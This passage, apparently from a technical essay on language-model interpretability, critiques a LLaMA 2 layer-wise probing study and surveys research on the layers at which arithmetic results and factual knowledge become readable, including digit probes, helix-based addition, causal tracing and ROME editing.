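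### The 45% on MPS-Rea

Most of the support for the claim that reasoning is present in every layer comes from MPS-Rea. It is the only set on which the first layer scores far above the apparent chance level, at about 45% compared with 20%.

The three models have different weights, widths and depths, but after one layer they get 448, 449 and 447 of the 1,000 questions right. Independent guesses with the same success rate would typically differ by about 20 questions. The 7B score then stays between 44.6% and 44.9% through layer 14. A rule based on visible features of the options explains the agreement more easily than reasoning does, because it would pick the same answers in every model. Reasoning would have to reach the same level in three different networks after one layer, then not improve over the next dozen.

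Length could be this feature here as well, if solutions with reasoning errors tend to be longer than correct ones. But in the example that Chen and colleagues print, about monkeys dividing bananas, one of the wrong solutions is shorter than the correct one. One example out of 1,000 can't settle the question, but it is a reason not to treat length as established. The feature could also be style, since the correct solution in that example uses "bunches" of bananas where the wrong ones use "piles". The wrong options all come from the fine-tuned 13B model, so if the correct ones have a different origin, wording alone might help to tell them apart.

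The 20% chance level is also uncertain. A guesser's expected score is the average of 1/n over the questions, where n is the number of options, and this is never lower than 1 divided by the average n. If 800 questions had two options and the other 200 had 16 or 17, the average would still be 4.9, but guessing would score about 41%. That case is extreme, but the number of options is bound to vary, because the fine-tuned model made more kinds of mistakes on some problems than on others. Chance may therefore be higher than 20%, which would make the gap to 45% smaller.

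Chen and colleagues also report that accuracy on MPS-Rea falls steeply in all three models for problems with seven reasoning steps. If these harder problems also have more wrong options, part of the fall comes from lower chance accuracy.

### What the trends can still show

The trend across layers arguably matters more than the accuracy at any one layer, because any bias in the answer options is the same at every layer of a task. A rising curve should therefore still show where the relevant information appears.

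This would work if the bias had the same effect at every depth, but it probably doesn't. When a layer's readout gives nearly equal probabilities to all tokens, its choice of option depends almost entirely on length. Length matters less in a later layer that makes confident predictions about wording. On MPS-Cal, the 7B curve climbs from 8% to about 29%, which Chen and colleagues connect with growing computational ability. But a gradually fading bias towards the wrong options would produce the same climb, from far below chance to roughly chance, without any ability to calculate.

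The reply is stronger where the curve ends well above chance. A fading bias alone can't explain the 70B model's rise on MPS-Cal from layer 68 on, or the LAMA curves, which end at more than five times the chance level. We can learn something about depth from these trends, at least as seen through the output head.

The 7B model's performance on MPS-Rea does not fit the description of a small, steady improvement. Its score rises from 44.8 at layer 1 to 52.1 at layer 26, falls to 42.2 at layer 31, and ends at 47.0. The final layer, which produces the model's actual output, therefore scores 5.1 points lower than layer 26. Chen and colleagues mention peaks before the last layer and suspect they are due to a lack of suitable training texts, but say they cannot prove this directly.

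### Facts and the last layer

LAMA is the test set on which LLaMA 2 does best relative to chance, but the reported layer scores contain an error. The rows for the 13B and 70B models are identical to two decimal places from layer 1 to layer 29, which would not happen with two networks that have different weights. At layer 30 the 13B score jumps from 21.08 to 50.16, while the 70B score rises smoothly to 22.04. This suggests that the shared values belong to the 70B model and were copied into the 13B row by mistake. If so, the 13B model's true scores below layer 30 are unknown, and the jump is not evidence about LLaMA. The error also removes some of the support for the claim that the lower layers of different model sizes behave alike.

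In the other two curves, facts become readable lower in the network than the paper claims. The 70B model reaches half of its total rise on LAMA at layer 41, just past the middle. At three quarters of its depth it scores 50.4%, and at the end 58.7%. The 7B model scores 47.5% at three quarters of its depth. By that point, both have made more than 80% of their total rise.

The score jumps oddly at the last layer. In the 7B model, it falls from 51.4 at layer 29 to 48.1 at layer 31, then rises to 57.9 at layer 32. In the 70B model, it falls from 52.1 at layer 67 to 49.7 at layer 79, then rises to 58.7 at layer 80. Chen and colleagues conclude that the last layer holds the most factual knowledge. Taken literally, this would mean that layer 80 alone adds nine points of knowledge after the previous dozen layers added none.

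A change in the readout could produce the same jump. At the last layer, the readout is the model's output, which always includes the final normalisation. This step divides the hidden state by its overall size and then multiplies each of its numbers by a separate trained factor. If the program left this step out for the other layers, as the implementation on Hugging Face does, then the last point on the curve comes from a different procedure. The trained factors change the direction of the vector, so they can change which option wins even if its size makes no difference. The 13B model's score rises by only 1.4 points at the last layer, which counts against this explanation, but the same row contains the copying error, so it isn't reliable evidence.

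Even a correctly normalised readout could jump at the last layer, because that layer may only convert an answer already present into the format the output head uses. The later layers did this in the invented parity example.

### How the tuned lens corrects the readout

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues addresses this mismatch of formats. It inserts a trained translation between each layer and the output head:

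p(ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(A(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ)))

Each layer has its own matrix A(ℓ) and vector b(ℓ). If a layer stores the answer along one direction and the output head reads another, A(ℓ) can rotate the first onto the second. The vector b(ℓ) corrects a constant offset, such as a general preference for certain words. LLaMA 2 7B has hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so the matrix and vector for each layer contain 4,096² + 4,096, or about 16.8 million, trained values.

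The training uses ordinary text and needs no labelled answers. It minimises the difference between the lens's prediction and the model's own final prediction, measured as

Σ p_final · log(p_final / p(ℓ)), summed over the vocabulary

A probe trained on LAMA could learn facts or shortcuts from its labelled examples. The tuned lens avoids this because it doesn't use those examples and instead predicts the model's final output from what the layer already contains. However, this means it doesn't credit a layer with a correct answer that later layers discard.

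Applying the lens to LAMA would help to interpret the last jump. If layer 79 of the 70B model scored close to 58% through the lens, the jump would come from the readout. If it stayed near 50%, the last layer would be making a change that a linear translation can't reproduce.

Another way to get text out of the middle layers is to train the model itself. *Investigating Acceleration of LLaMA Inference by Enabling Intermediate Layer Decoding* (2024) did this with LLaMA 2 7B and 13B, then skipped the remaining layers whenever a middle layer predicted a word with high confidence. This saved 38% and 46% of the computation, respectively, without loss of quality. The architecture therefore doesn't force middle layers to have low readout scores. But the training changed the weights, so we can't infer from this result what those layers contained before.

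A readout also can't show where a fact is stored. The weights that encode the capital of France might be in layer 10, even if the answer becomes readable only at layer 25. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) tested storage more directly by deleting blocks of layers, repairing the damage with a little training, and checking whether the model could still answer questions. In some models, they could remove a large share of the layers before performance dropped much. This is evidence against the idea that the top layers store most of a model's knowledge.

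### The cross-lingual result

Chen and colleagues also used MPS-Cal and MPS-Rea to test other languages. They translated the correct option into Spanish, French, Chinese or Thai and left the question and the wrong options in English. Unlike in the earlier tests, scores fell with depth, most in the 13B model, and recovered slightly near the top without returning to their early level. The decline was much smaller in the upper layers of the 70B model. Chen and colleagues concluded that the lower layers preserve features common to many languages and that this ability fades with depth.

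A simpler explanation for the falling scores is a growing bias toward English rather than a loss of Spanish. The correct answer is the only option that isn't in English, and it follows an English question and several English examples. A good language model should therefore give it a low probability, even if it can process Spanish perfectly. This effect gets stronger as a layer's readout gets better at predicting English text. A control could translate one of the wrong options instead. If its probability also fell in the upper layers, the result would reflect the change of language rather than the mathematics.

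Chen and colleagues report that French and Spanish score about as well as English in the early layers. On MPS-Rea, that means roughly 45%, which three different models reach after one layer, so the "multilingual ability" may be the same surface cue, which remains after translation. Thai could help test this, because LLaMA 2's vocabulary breaks Thai into many short pieces, and a preference for few tokens should lower Thai's early scores. The paper describes the lower layers as comparable across languages but names only French and Spanish as matching English, so this explanation remains untested.

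The LLaMA 2 study supports its interpretation with t-SNE maps, which arrange vectors in two dimensions so that neighbours stay close. At the first layer the English, French and Spanish texts nearly blend together, and at the last layer the languages form separate groups. The separation at the last layer fits the study's interpretation, but it would also fit if that layer encoded which language the next word will be in. Chinese and Thai are already apart from the others at the first layer, which is difficult to reconcile with features shared by all languages.

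### Does size help reasoning but not facts or arithmetic?

The average scores for whole-number arithmetic are 67.9, 70.6 and 70.8, and they look like a plateau. The separate operations show something else. These are the scores for five- and six-digit whole numbers, with 200 questions in each cell and a standard error of at most 3.5 points:

| Operation | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 89.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
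| Subtraction | 83.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Multiplication | 53.0 | 63.5 | 77.0 |
| Division | 30.5 | 25.5 | 23.0 |
| Two operations | 48.5 | 53.5 | 41.0 |
| Three operations | 17.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 |

Accuracy on multiplication rises by 24 points from the smallest model to the largest, and accuracy on addition and subtraction rises until it can't go any higher. Division and three-step expressions are near chance or below it at every size, so they can't show an improvement in calculation. The average is nearly flat because it combines these cases with easy sums on which even the 7B model is almost perfect, so it doesn't show that size makes no difference to arithmetic.

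The prompt may have lowered the scores for expressions with several operations. In the solved examples, such expressions come with their intermediate steps, as in "156-3=153", but the answer options contain only the final number. A model that has learned the pattern from the examples will assign a low probability to all four options, because none of them starts with an intermediate step.

The multiplication questions have a different weakness. The product of 123,456 and 234,567 is 28,958,703,552, and a wrong option might be 28,958,703,541. These options differ only in their last two digits, so the model has to predict only those. The last digit is easy to get, since 6 × 7 ends in 2. If wrong options differ from the right one by a random whole number up to 20, a system that could work out only the last digit would score about 86%, so the 70B model's score of 77 doesn't show that it can multiply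 six-digit numbers.

The study's factual scores are effectively flat across model sizes, since a difference of 0.8 points on 3,070 questions could easily be due to chance. But this does not show that larger models know no more facts. All three models had the same training data, and in Meta's own evaluation the average score on two sets of open factual questions rose from 48.9 for the 7B model to 55.4 for the 13B and 63.6 for the 70B. Some LAMA questions may not detect such gains. One of the solved examples in the prompt is "G20 consists of ___", with the answer "Canada", though any other member would be equally correct. If many test questions have several valid answers like this, they could limit scores to a level that the 7B model already reaches.

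Chen and colleagues can answer that they never claimed to measure generation. A small model may hold a fact but fail to produce it unprompted, and answer options would then reveal knowledge that open questions miss. This is a fair point about LAMA, and it could explain part of the disagreement with Meta's figures. But it also narrows the conclusion. The data support only the claim that the larger LLaMA 2 models are no better at picking the listed term in this sample of LAMA. The paper makes a much stronger claim, that size imparts almost no additional knowledge.

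The evidence that the 70B model reasons better comes mostly from MPS-Cal, where it scores about eight standard errors above chance, too large a margin to plausibly be luck, while the two smaller models score no better than chance. The size of the gap is less certain because a fine-tuned 13B model wrote the wrong options. The original 13B model shares most of that model's training, so it probably favors these wrong answers more than the 70B model does, which may make the test unusually hard for it. On MPS-Rea, the advantage of size depends on the layer, since the 70B model's final score of 51.9 is no higher than the 7B model's 52.1 at layer 26.

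The paper also claims that reasoning improves only beyond a certain size. Three sizes are too few to locate a threshold, and they are unevenly spaced. The model nearly doubles in size from 7B to 13B but grows more than fivefold from 13B to 70B, so even a smooth trend would put most of the improvement in the second step. MPS-Cal rises by 1.5 points in the first step and 18 in the second, which is a steeper increase than a smooth trend would produce. ReClor improves more in the first step, by 3.7 points compared with 2.7 in the second, but neither change is large enough to rule out chance.

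## At which layers can arithmetic be read?

In the LLaMA 2 study, calculations with long numbers succeeded only in the higher layers, yet probes can find numbers in a model's hidden states from the first layer on. These results are compatible because answering "226 − 68 =" takes the two operands, the operation, the result, and the token or tokens that spell out the result, and each can become readable at a different depth.

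Models also split numbers differently. Llama 3 has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, while LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B, another decoder, use a separate token for each digit. GPT-J, an older 28-layer decoder used in several arithmetic studies, has single tokens for numbers up to 361.

### The size of the operands

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B 9,000 addition questions with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the logarithm of an operand from the hidden state at its last digit. At every layer, including the first, the predictions tracked the true values closely, but fewer than half were within 1% of the right number.

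The close match is less informative than it looks, because a number's length largely determines its logarithm. The dataset contains equally many numbers of each length. If they are evenly distributed within each length, a probe that used only the digit count would explain 99% of the variance, but its prediction would be within 1% of the right number only about 1% of the time. The predictions from the first layer of LLaMA 2 7B look something like this, forming one flat band for each length. By layer 10 they lie very close to the true values, and by layer 30 they are noisier again.

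As a control, Zhu and colleagues also trained probes to predict a random number with as many digits as the operands. These probes consistently did worse than the probes for the operands themselves, which shows that the hidden states contain more than the operands' length.

### Digits on a circle

A rough size is not enough for an exact sum. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, therefore trained a separate probe for each digit. They placed the digit d on a circle,

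circle(d) = (cos(36° × d), sin(36° × d))

so that 5 lies opposite 0, and 9 is next to 0 as well as 8. The probe multiplies the hidden state by a matrix with two rows to predict these two coordinates, and the angle gives the digit. It is still a linear probe, and only its target is circular.

They used the numbers up to 2,000 and held out 200 for testing. Averaged over the layers from 3 up, the base-10 probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In other bases, the figure was usually at most 20%. Base 9 also needs up to four digits for these numbers, so having fewer digits doesn't fully explain base 10's advantage.

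A probe that placed all 2,000 values on one circle succeeded less than 1% of the time, but the hidden states could still encode the number's size. On the circle for a single digit, neighbours are 36° apart, so a reading can be off by almost 18° and still give the right digit. With 2,000 values, neighbours are 0.18° apart, so the reading has to be accurate to 0.09°. The same hidden state can therefore hold both the number's rough size, as Zhu and colleagues found, and its exact digits.

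The depth at which a number can be read also depends on how it is written. When Levy and Geva applied their Llama 3 probes to the words "zero" to "fifty", which were not in the training data, accuracy peaked at 69% at layer 14. For numerals, accuracy was already high at layer 3.

### Does the model use these numbers?

Zhu and colleagues patched hidden states in Mistral 7B as it added 5678 and 1234, which sum to 6912. They ran the model again with 9999 in place of 5678, saved the hidden states at layer 8 from that run, and inserted them into the original run one digit at a time. Replacing the state at "5" changed the answer to 10912, which is 9678 + 1234, and replacing the state at "8" changed it to 6913, which is 5679 + 1234.

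In the second result, the inserted state contained something close to 9999, since a probe on the last digit can read the approximate size of the whole number. If Mistral had used that value, the answer would have been 11233, but the patch transferred only the final digit. Probes could also read the operands at every later token in the question, yet patching the ordinary words there had almost no effect. Much of the operand information that probes can read therefore doesn't affect the answer.

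Levy and Geva edited the digits directly at layer 3 of Llama 3 8B. They turned one digit halfway round its circle, so that 375 should become 325, and had the model complete "375 + 0 =". The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and something close to it in about half. Substituting a random number would succeed 0.1% of the time, so the circles affect the output. But the success rate is far below the probes' 91% accuracy, even though Levy and Geva amplified the edited part of the state 19-fold. They suggest that the model may contain other representations of the number, or may have passed some information on before layer 3.

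### The operation, and the move to the last token

The model generates its answer after the last token of the question, so information about the operands and the operation has to reach that token. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) traced this movement in GPT-J with a form of activation patching that replaces the output of a single MLP or attention block, not the whole hidden state.

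The operand tokens mattered most at the first MLP. At the last token, the attention blocks in layers 11 to 18 had large effects, strongest at layer 13, followed by the MLPs around layer 20. Zhu and colleagues found a similar transition in Mistral 7B. Before layer 14, patching the number tokens changed the answer and patching the last token mostly did not. After layer 20, the effects were reversed.

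To locate the operation, Stolfo and colleagues kept the operands and changed "sum" to "product". The early MLPs at the operator token had a strong effect, as did the same attention and MLP blocks at the last token. But this change also alters the result, so the effect of the late MLPs may come from the result rather than the operation.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that the operation affects which parts of the later layers compute the answer. In Llama 3 8B, about 45% of the most important neurons (internal units of an MLP) for each of the four basic operations were unique to that operation.

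### The result

Nikankin and colleagues also trained a linear probe at every layer and token of Llama 3 8B to choose the answer from 1,000 possible numbers. They used only questions that the model answered correctly. The probes were accurate only at the last token, starting at layer 16, halfway through the model.

A probe for a sum can be misleading, because addition is itself a linear operation. Suppose the hidden state at the last token contains both operands, a along a direction u and b along a direction v. Then

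(u + v) · h = u · h + v · h = a + b

A probe with weights u + v would give the sum even before the model had added the two numbers. This could affect the probes that Zhu and colleagues trained for the result at the last token. It is less likely to explain the exact answers that Nikankin and colleagues read, because adding two slightly inaccurate readings seldom gives an exact sum. In GPT-J, for example, a straight line fits the representations of the numbers 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997, but adding along that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100. GPT-J itself got over 80% right.

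Stolfo and colleagues separated the effect of the result from that of the operands by patching MLP outputs between questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. If an MLP adds only information about the result, the patch should make no difference. In GPT-J, the MLPs in the upper half of the layers at the last token accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all MLPs when the answers differed, but 4.4% when they were the same. In LLaMA 7B, the share fell from 36.1% to 7.5%. Their share was also much lower when GPT-J had to repeat a number from the question (8.7%) or recall a fact (4.2%), so these MLPs do more than produce an answer of the right type.

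This late activity depends on whether the model has learned the task. On three-operand problems, Pythia 2.8B showed little of it before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy to about 40%, and the late MLPs' share grew from 13.5% to 24.7%.

### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a method by which the MLPs could compute a sum. They studied additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In their account, the hidden state over a number a is approximately a weighted combination of nine quantities: a itself, plus

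cos(360° × a / T) and sin(360° × a / T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each period T defines a circle that the numbers go around once every T units. Combining a line with a circle makes a helix, and adding two numbers means adding their angles.

On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36°. For 3 + 9, the 3 lies at 108° and the 9 at 324°. These angles add up to 432°, a full turn plus 72°, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12.

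On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6°, so 3 lies at 10.8° and 9 at 32.4°. These angles add up to 43.2°, the position of 12. A small error could move the result to 11 or 13, but the other circle shows that the answer ends in 2, and 12 is the nearest such number. If the error on the large circle exceeds 18°, or five units, the nearest number ending in 2 is 2 or 22, and the answer is off by ten.

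Unlike ordinary addition, adding angles requires multiplying their coordinates:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

For 3 + 9, this gives (−0.31 × 0.81) − (0.95 × −0.59) = 0.31, the cosine of 72°. A linear probe can't multiply one input by another, so it can't compute the last digit of a sum from the circles of the two operands. Reading that digit at the last token is therefore better evidence that the model has added the two numbers than reading the sum's approximate size.

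Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching GPT-J. They replaced the hidden state over the first operand with its helix approximation and measured how much this raised the score of the corresponding answer. At the best layer, the helix raised the score by 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for the actual hidden state and 6.13 for a standard nine-dimensional summary of it. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no comparable effect. At the last token, a helix for a + b also worked well, which suggests that GPT-J builds the sum in this form. But they could not isolate the multiplication step, so their account of how the MLPs combine the two angles is still a hypothesis.

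| Step in GPT-J | Stolfo and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
|---|---|---|
| Attention brings the operands to the last token | Layers 11–18 | Mostly layers 9–14 |
| MLPs process the operands | Layers 14–18 | Layers 14–18, which build the sum |
| MLPs affect the result | Mainly layers 19–20, which add the result | Layers 19–27, which turn the sum into an answer token |

Stolfo and colleagues infer that the result first enters at layers 19 and 20, while Kantamneni and Tegmark think it is already present and these layers translate it. The patching experiment with equal answers is consistent with both views, because an MLP that translates a finished sum would also produce a different output whenever the sum changed. Kantamneni and Tegmark have more specific evidence. The MLP outputs in layers 14 to 18 fit the helix for a + b progressively better, and most of their effect on the answer passes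 through later layers.

### Writing out the answer

In GPT-J, the operands are available after the first layer, the sum forms just past the middle, and roughly the last third of the network turns it into a token. This would explain much of the late rise in the LLaMA 2 study. Its scores were most likely read from the output head, so they could miss a sum that was not yet in the output format.

Many of GPT-J's mistakes may arise in the last stage. When it gave a wrong number as the answer to an addition, the number was ten too low in 46% of cases and ten too high in 28%. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the answers that were ten too low did not occur mainly when the last digits added up to ten or more, as they would if the model were failing to carry. They attribute the errors to the step from the helix to the answer token, where the final scores tend to rise and fall with a period of 10,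 so numbers ten away from the right one also score highly.

The LLaMA 2 scores pose another difficulty because the model writes one digit at a time, from left to right. In 2331 + 2693 = 5024, the thousands digits add up to only 4. To write the 5, the model needs the carry from the hundreds, which depends on the carry from the tens. GPT-J and Llama 3 can write a small sum as one token, so their layers don't show when LLaMA 2 works out each digit. LLaMA 2 could compute the whole sum before writing the first digit, or repeat part of the work for each digit. Training digit probes on LLaMA 2 at each position of the answer, and comparing them with the output-head readout on the same questions, would help determine which it does.

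### A rotation or a collection of rules

Nikankin and colleagues studied some of the same models and concluded that the models use no single algorithm for arithmetic. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer in the second half of the network were enough to answer most arithmetic questions. One neuron in layer 24, for example, responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and makes answers in that range more likely. Others respond when an operand is even. The researchers could assign 91% of the important neurons to simple rules like these. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the questions it applied to by 29 points on average, from about 95%. The drop was limited partly because several rules support each answer.

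The two accounts overlap, because a neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave with a period of 2, which is one of the periods in the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark approximated about 4,600 important neurons in GPT-J using linear terms and waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and this preserved roughly 75% of the real neurons' performance. Some of the rules may therefore be components of a rotation.

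*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies another method, circuit tracing, to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method replaces the model's MLP neurons with 30 million "features" that are easier to interpret and traces how they influence one another. A reader's review of the paper describes a feature that responds to operands ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5, like an entry in an addition table. A rotation would have the same effect, since 216° + 324° = 540°, a full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5. A feature like this therefore can't show whether the model uses an addition table or rotation. The features also belong to a substitute that only approximates Claude, and Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

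Kantamneni and Tegmark's own results give the strongest reason to doubt that rotation is the whole explanation. In Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 98% of their additions correctly, the helix for the sum had less effect than in the two weaker models. The researchers suspect that Llama also uses other methods. In GPT-J, the helix captured less than the nine-dimensional summary did on multiplication by 1.5, integer division and a simple equation, so it doesn't fully describe how that model represents numbers either.

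### Longer numbers

Most of the detailed evidence comes from numbers that fit into one token. In GPT-J, the main direction along which numbers vary has a sharp break at 100, and Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that three-digit numbers occupy a different space. A probe for size trained on 0 to 99 could fail on three-digit numbers for that reason alone. A probe for the last digit may work better on them, since the periods 2, 5 and 10 also appear when the analysis covers all numbers from 0 to 360.

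Zhu and colleagues tested much longer numbers, probing the value of an eight-digit number after each successive digit. The share of predictions within 1% of the true value fell as the number grew, though less in Mistral 7B than in LLaMA 2. The correlation between predicted and true values stayed high throughout, so the models still encoded the number's approximate size. When the models wrote the sums themselves, accuracy dropped sharply at six digits.

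This decline in precision does not measure how well a probe transfers to longer numbers, because the training data included every length. Levy and Geva drew their held-out numbers from the same range as their training numbers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark did the same with the 20% of operands they set aside. These tests show that probes can interpolate between numbers they have seen. To test transfer, one would train a probe on numbers of up to three digits and apply it unchanged to longer ones. In Llama 3, this would also test whether the probe still works when a number takes more than one token.

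## At which layers can facts and truth be read?

Researchers use the term "factual knowledge" for four different abilities. One is recalling an attribute from the model's weights, as when a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". Unlike "226 − 68 =", that prompt doesn't contain the information needed to work out the answer. The other abilities are encoding a quantity such as a city's latitude, keeping track of a fact given in the prompt, and telling true statements from false ones. The four become readable at different depths and over different tokens, which explains much of the disagreement about whether facts are in the middle layers or at the top.

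### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the hidden states on which recall depends. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that uses one prompt instead of two. They add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, here "Space Needle", so that the model usually no longer gives the correct answer. Then they restore one hidden state to its value in the normal run. The effect of that state is how much restoring it raises the probability of the correct answer.

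*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) shows a trace of the Space Needle prompt. The model normally gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, and noise lowers this to 0.001. In a hypothetical case where restoring some state raised the probability to 0.462, the effect would be 0.461, or half of the drop caused by the noise.

Meng and colleagues averaged such effects over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a decoder with 48 layers. Noise lowered the probability of the answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer-15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring late-layer states at the prompt's last token also had strong effects, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction from there.

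At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. "Middle" is a loose term here, since layer 15 of 48 is at a relative depth of 0.31.

### From the subject to the answer

Causal tracing shows where restoring a state helps, but not how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes this process as three steps, based on tests of GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J with about 1,200 correctly answered questions per model.

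In the early layers, the MLPs add many attributes of the subject to the hidden state at the subject's last token. Geva and colleagues measured this by applying the output head to that state and calculating what share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens, excluding common words, appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share was nearly 50% in the upper layers, compared with 4% for the averaged embeddings of the subject's tokens in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. For "Iron Man", the list at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs reduced the share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

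Next, information about the relation ("is in the city of") reaches the last token of the prompt. Geva and colleagues found this by blocking attention from the last token to earlier tokens, several layers at a time. The probability of the answer fell by 35 to 45% when they blocked attention to the words outside the subject, and by up to 60% when they blocked attention to the subject in later layers.

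Finally, attention in the upper layers brings the requested attribute to the last token. For 68% of the questions in GPT-2 XL, the output head ranked the model's answer first when applied to the attention update of at least one layer, compared with 31% for the MLP updates.

At the moment of transfer, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, out of a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens. Attention therefore picks out one attribute from many, determined by the relation, rather than copying a finished answer.

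Blocking can miss information that reached the last token before the blocked layers, and the output head is unreliable for reading early hidden states. Geva and colleagues doubt that this unreliability explains the growing share of attributes, because the share also rises in the last few layers, where the readout is more accurate.

### Why both "middle" and "top" can be right

The average results for GPT-2 XL suggest how it answers the Space Needle prompt, although any single fact may take a different course.

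| Step | Token | Layers | How researchers detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs add attributes of the Space Needle | "le", the end of "Needle" | Strongest effect around layer 15 | Restoring the hidden state brings back part of the probability of "Seattle" |
| Attention brings in the relation | "of" | Before the attribute arrives | Blocking attention to "is in the city of" lowers the probability |
| Attention brings in "Seattle" | "of" | Mostly the upper half | The output head ranks "Seattle" first in an attention update |
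| The model predicts the next word | "of" | 48 | "Seattle" is the output |

Restoring hidden states over "le", in the subject, locates the fact around layer 15. Applying the output head to the hidden states over "of", at the end of the prompt, shows little before the upper half of the network, so a researcher using this method may report that facts are in the top layers. The results don't conflict, because the first method measures causal effect and the second measures readiness for output. The factual scores in the LLaMA 2 study, which rose with depth and jumped at the last layer, most likely measured readiness for output.

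Neither measurement shows which weights store the association. The MLPs near layer 15 are the obvious candidates, but some of it may be stored in the upper half, in the attention heads that retrieve the answer. In 30% of the cases where attention delivered the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose own weights link the subject to the attribute.

### Does location show where to edit?

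Meng and colleagues tested their account by rewriting facts. Their editing method, ROME, treats one matrix W in an MLP as a memory that returns a value v when multiplied by a key k. The key represents the subject, and an optimisation finds a value that makes the model give the new answer, such as Paris for the location of the Space Needle. The edited matrix is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

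where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and helps to limit the damage to other memories. Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the matrix now returns the new value for this subject. On a standard set of editing tasks, ROME produced the new answer 99.8% of the time.

In GPT-J, the size of the causal tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how well editing a fact there worked, although the two should be related if facts are stored where the effect is largest. Hase and colleagues edited 652 facts, each at several layers, and compared success with the tracing effect at the same layer. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

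ROME's high success rate can't be the main reason for the missing relationship between tracing results and editing success. Its average score exceeded 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

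They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, a successful edit at layer 6 doesn't show that the fact was stored there before, only that changing layer 6 can change the answer. ROME's success would then also be weaker evidence for the account it was meant to test. Causal tracing could still correctly identify which hidden states carry the information.

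### Places and dates

Researchers can also use probes to look for facts at the subject. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA 2 and Pythia models the names of places, historical figures and works of art, as well as news headlines. Linear probes on the hidden state at the last token of each name or headline predicted latitude and longitude for places and dates for the rest. The fit improved smoothly over the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

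The table shows R² for linear probes at 60% of each LLaMA 2 model's depth. R² is the share of the variation that the probes explained on held-out examples.

| Model | World | US | New York City | Historical figures | Art and entertainment | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| 13B | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| 70B | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |

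Larger models did better on every dataset, with the biggest gains on headlines and on New York City, where most of the places are obscure. Non-linear probes did little better than linear ones.

In the 70B model, information about places became no easier to read after around layer 40. At about that layer, the factual scores in the LLaMA 2 study had made only half of their total rise. The two studies used different facts, but we would expect this contrast if attributes become readable at the name first and reach the output format later.

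A probe could reach a high R² for the whole world even if the model had no map and its hidden states encoded only each place's country. The probe could learn from its training data where each country lies and put every town at the centre of its country. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured the error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so guessing would give 0.5. For the 70B model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out.

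The probes placed unseen countries in roughly the right direction but not at the right position. This is better than knowledge of country names alone would allow, though the hidden states might still encode only broader regions. Gurnee and Tegmark call the result weak evidence.

They also found single neurons that track place or time. In LLaMA 2 7B, they fixed the activation of one neuron in layer 19 at different values while the model completed sentences about when a famous song, film or book was written. This changed the predicted decade in all three cases, so at least some of the information about time affects the output.

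### Facts given in the prompt

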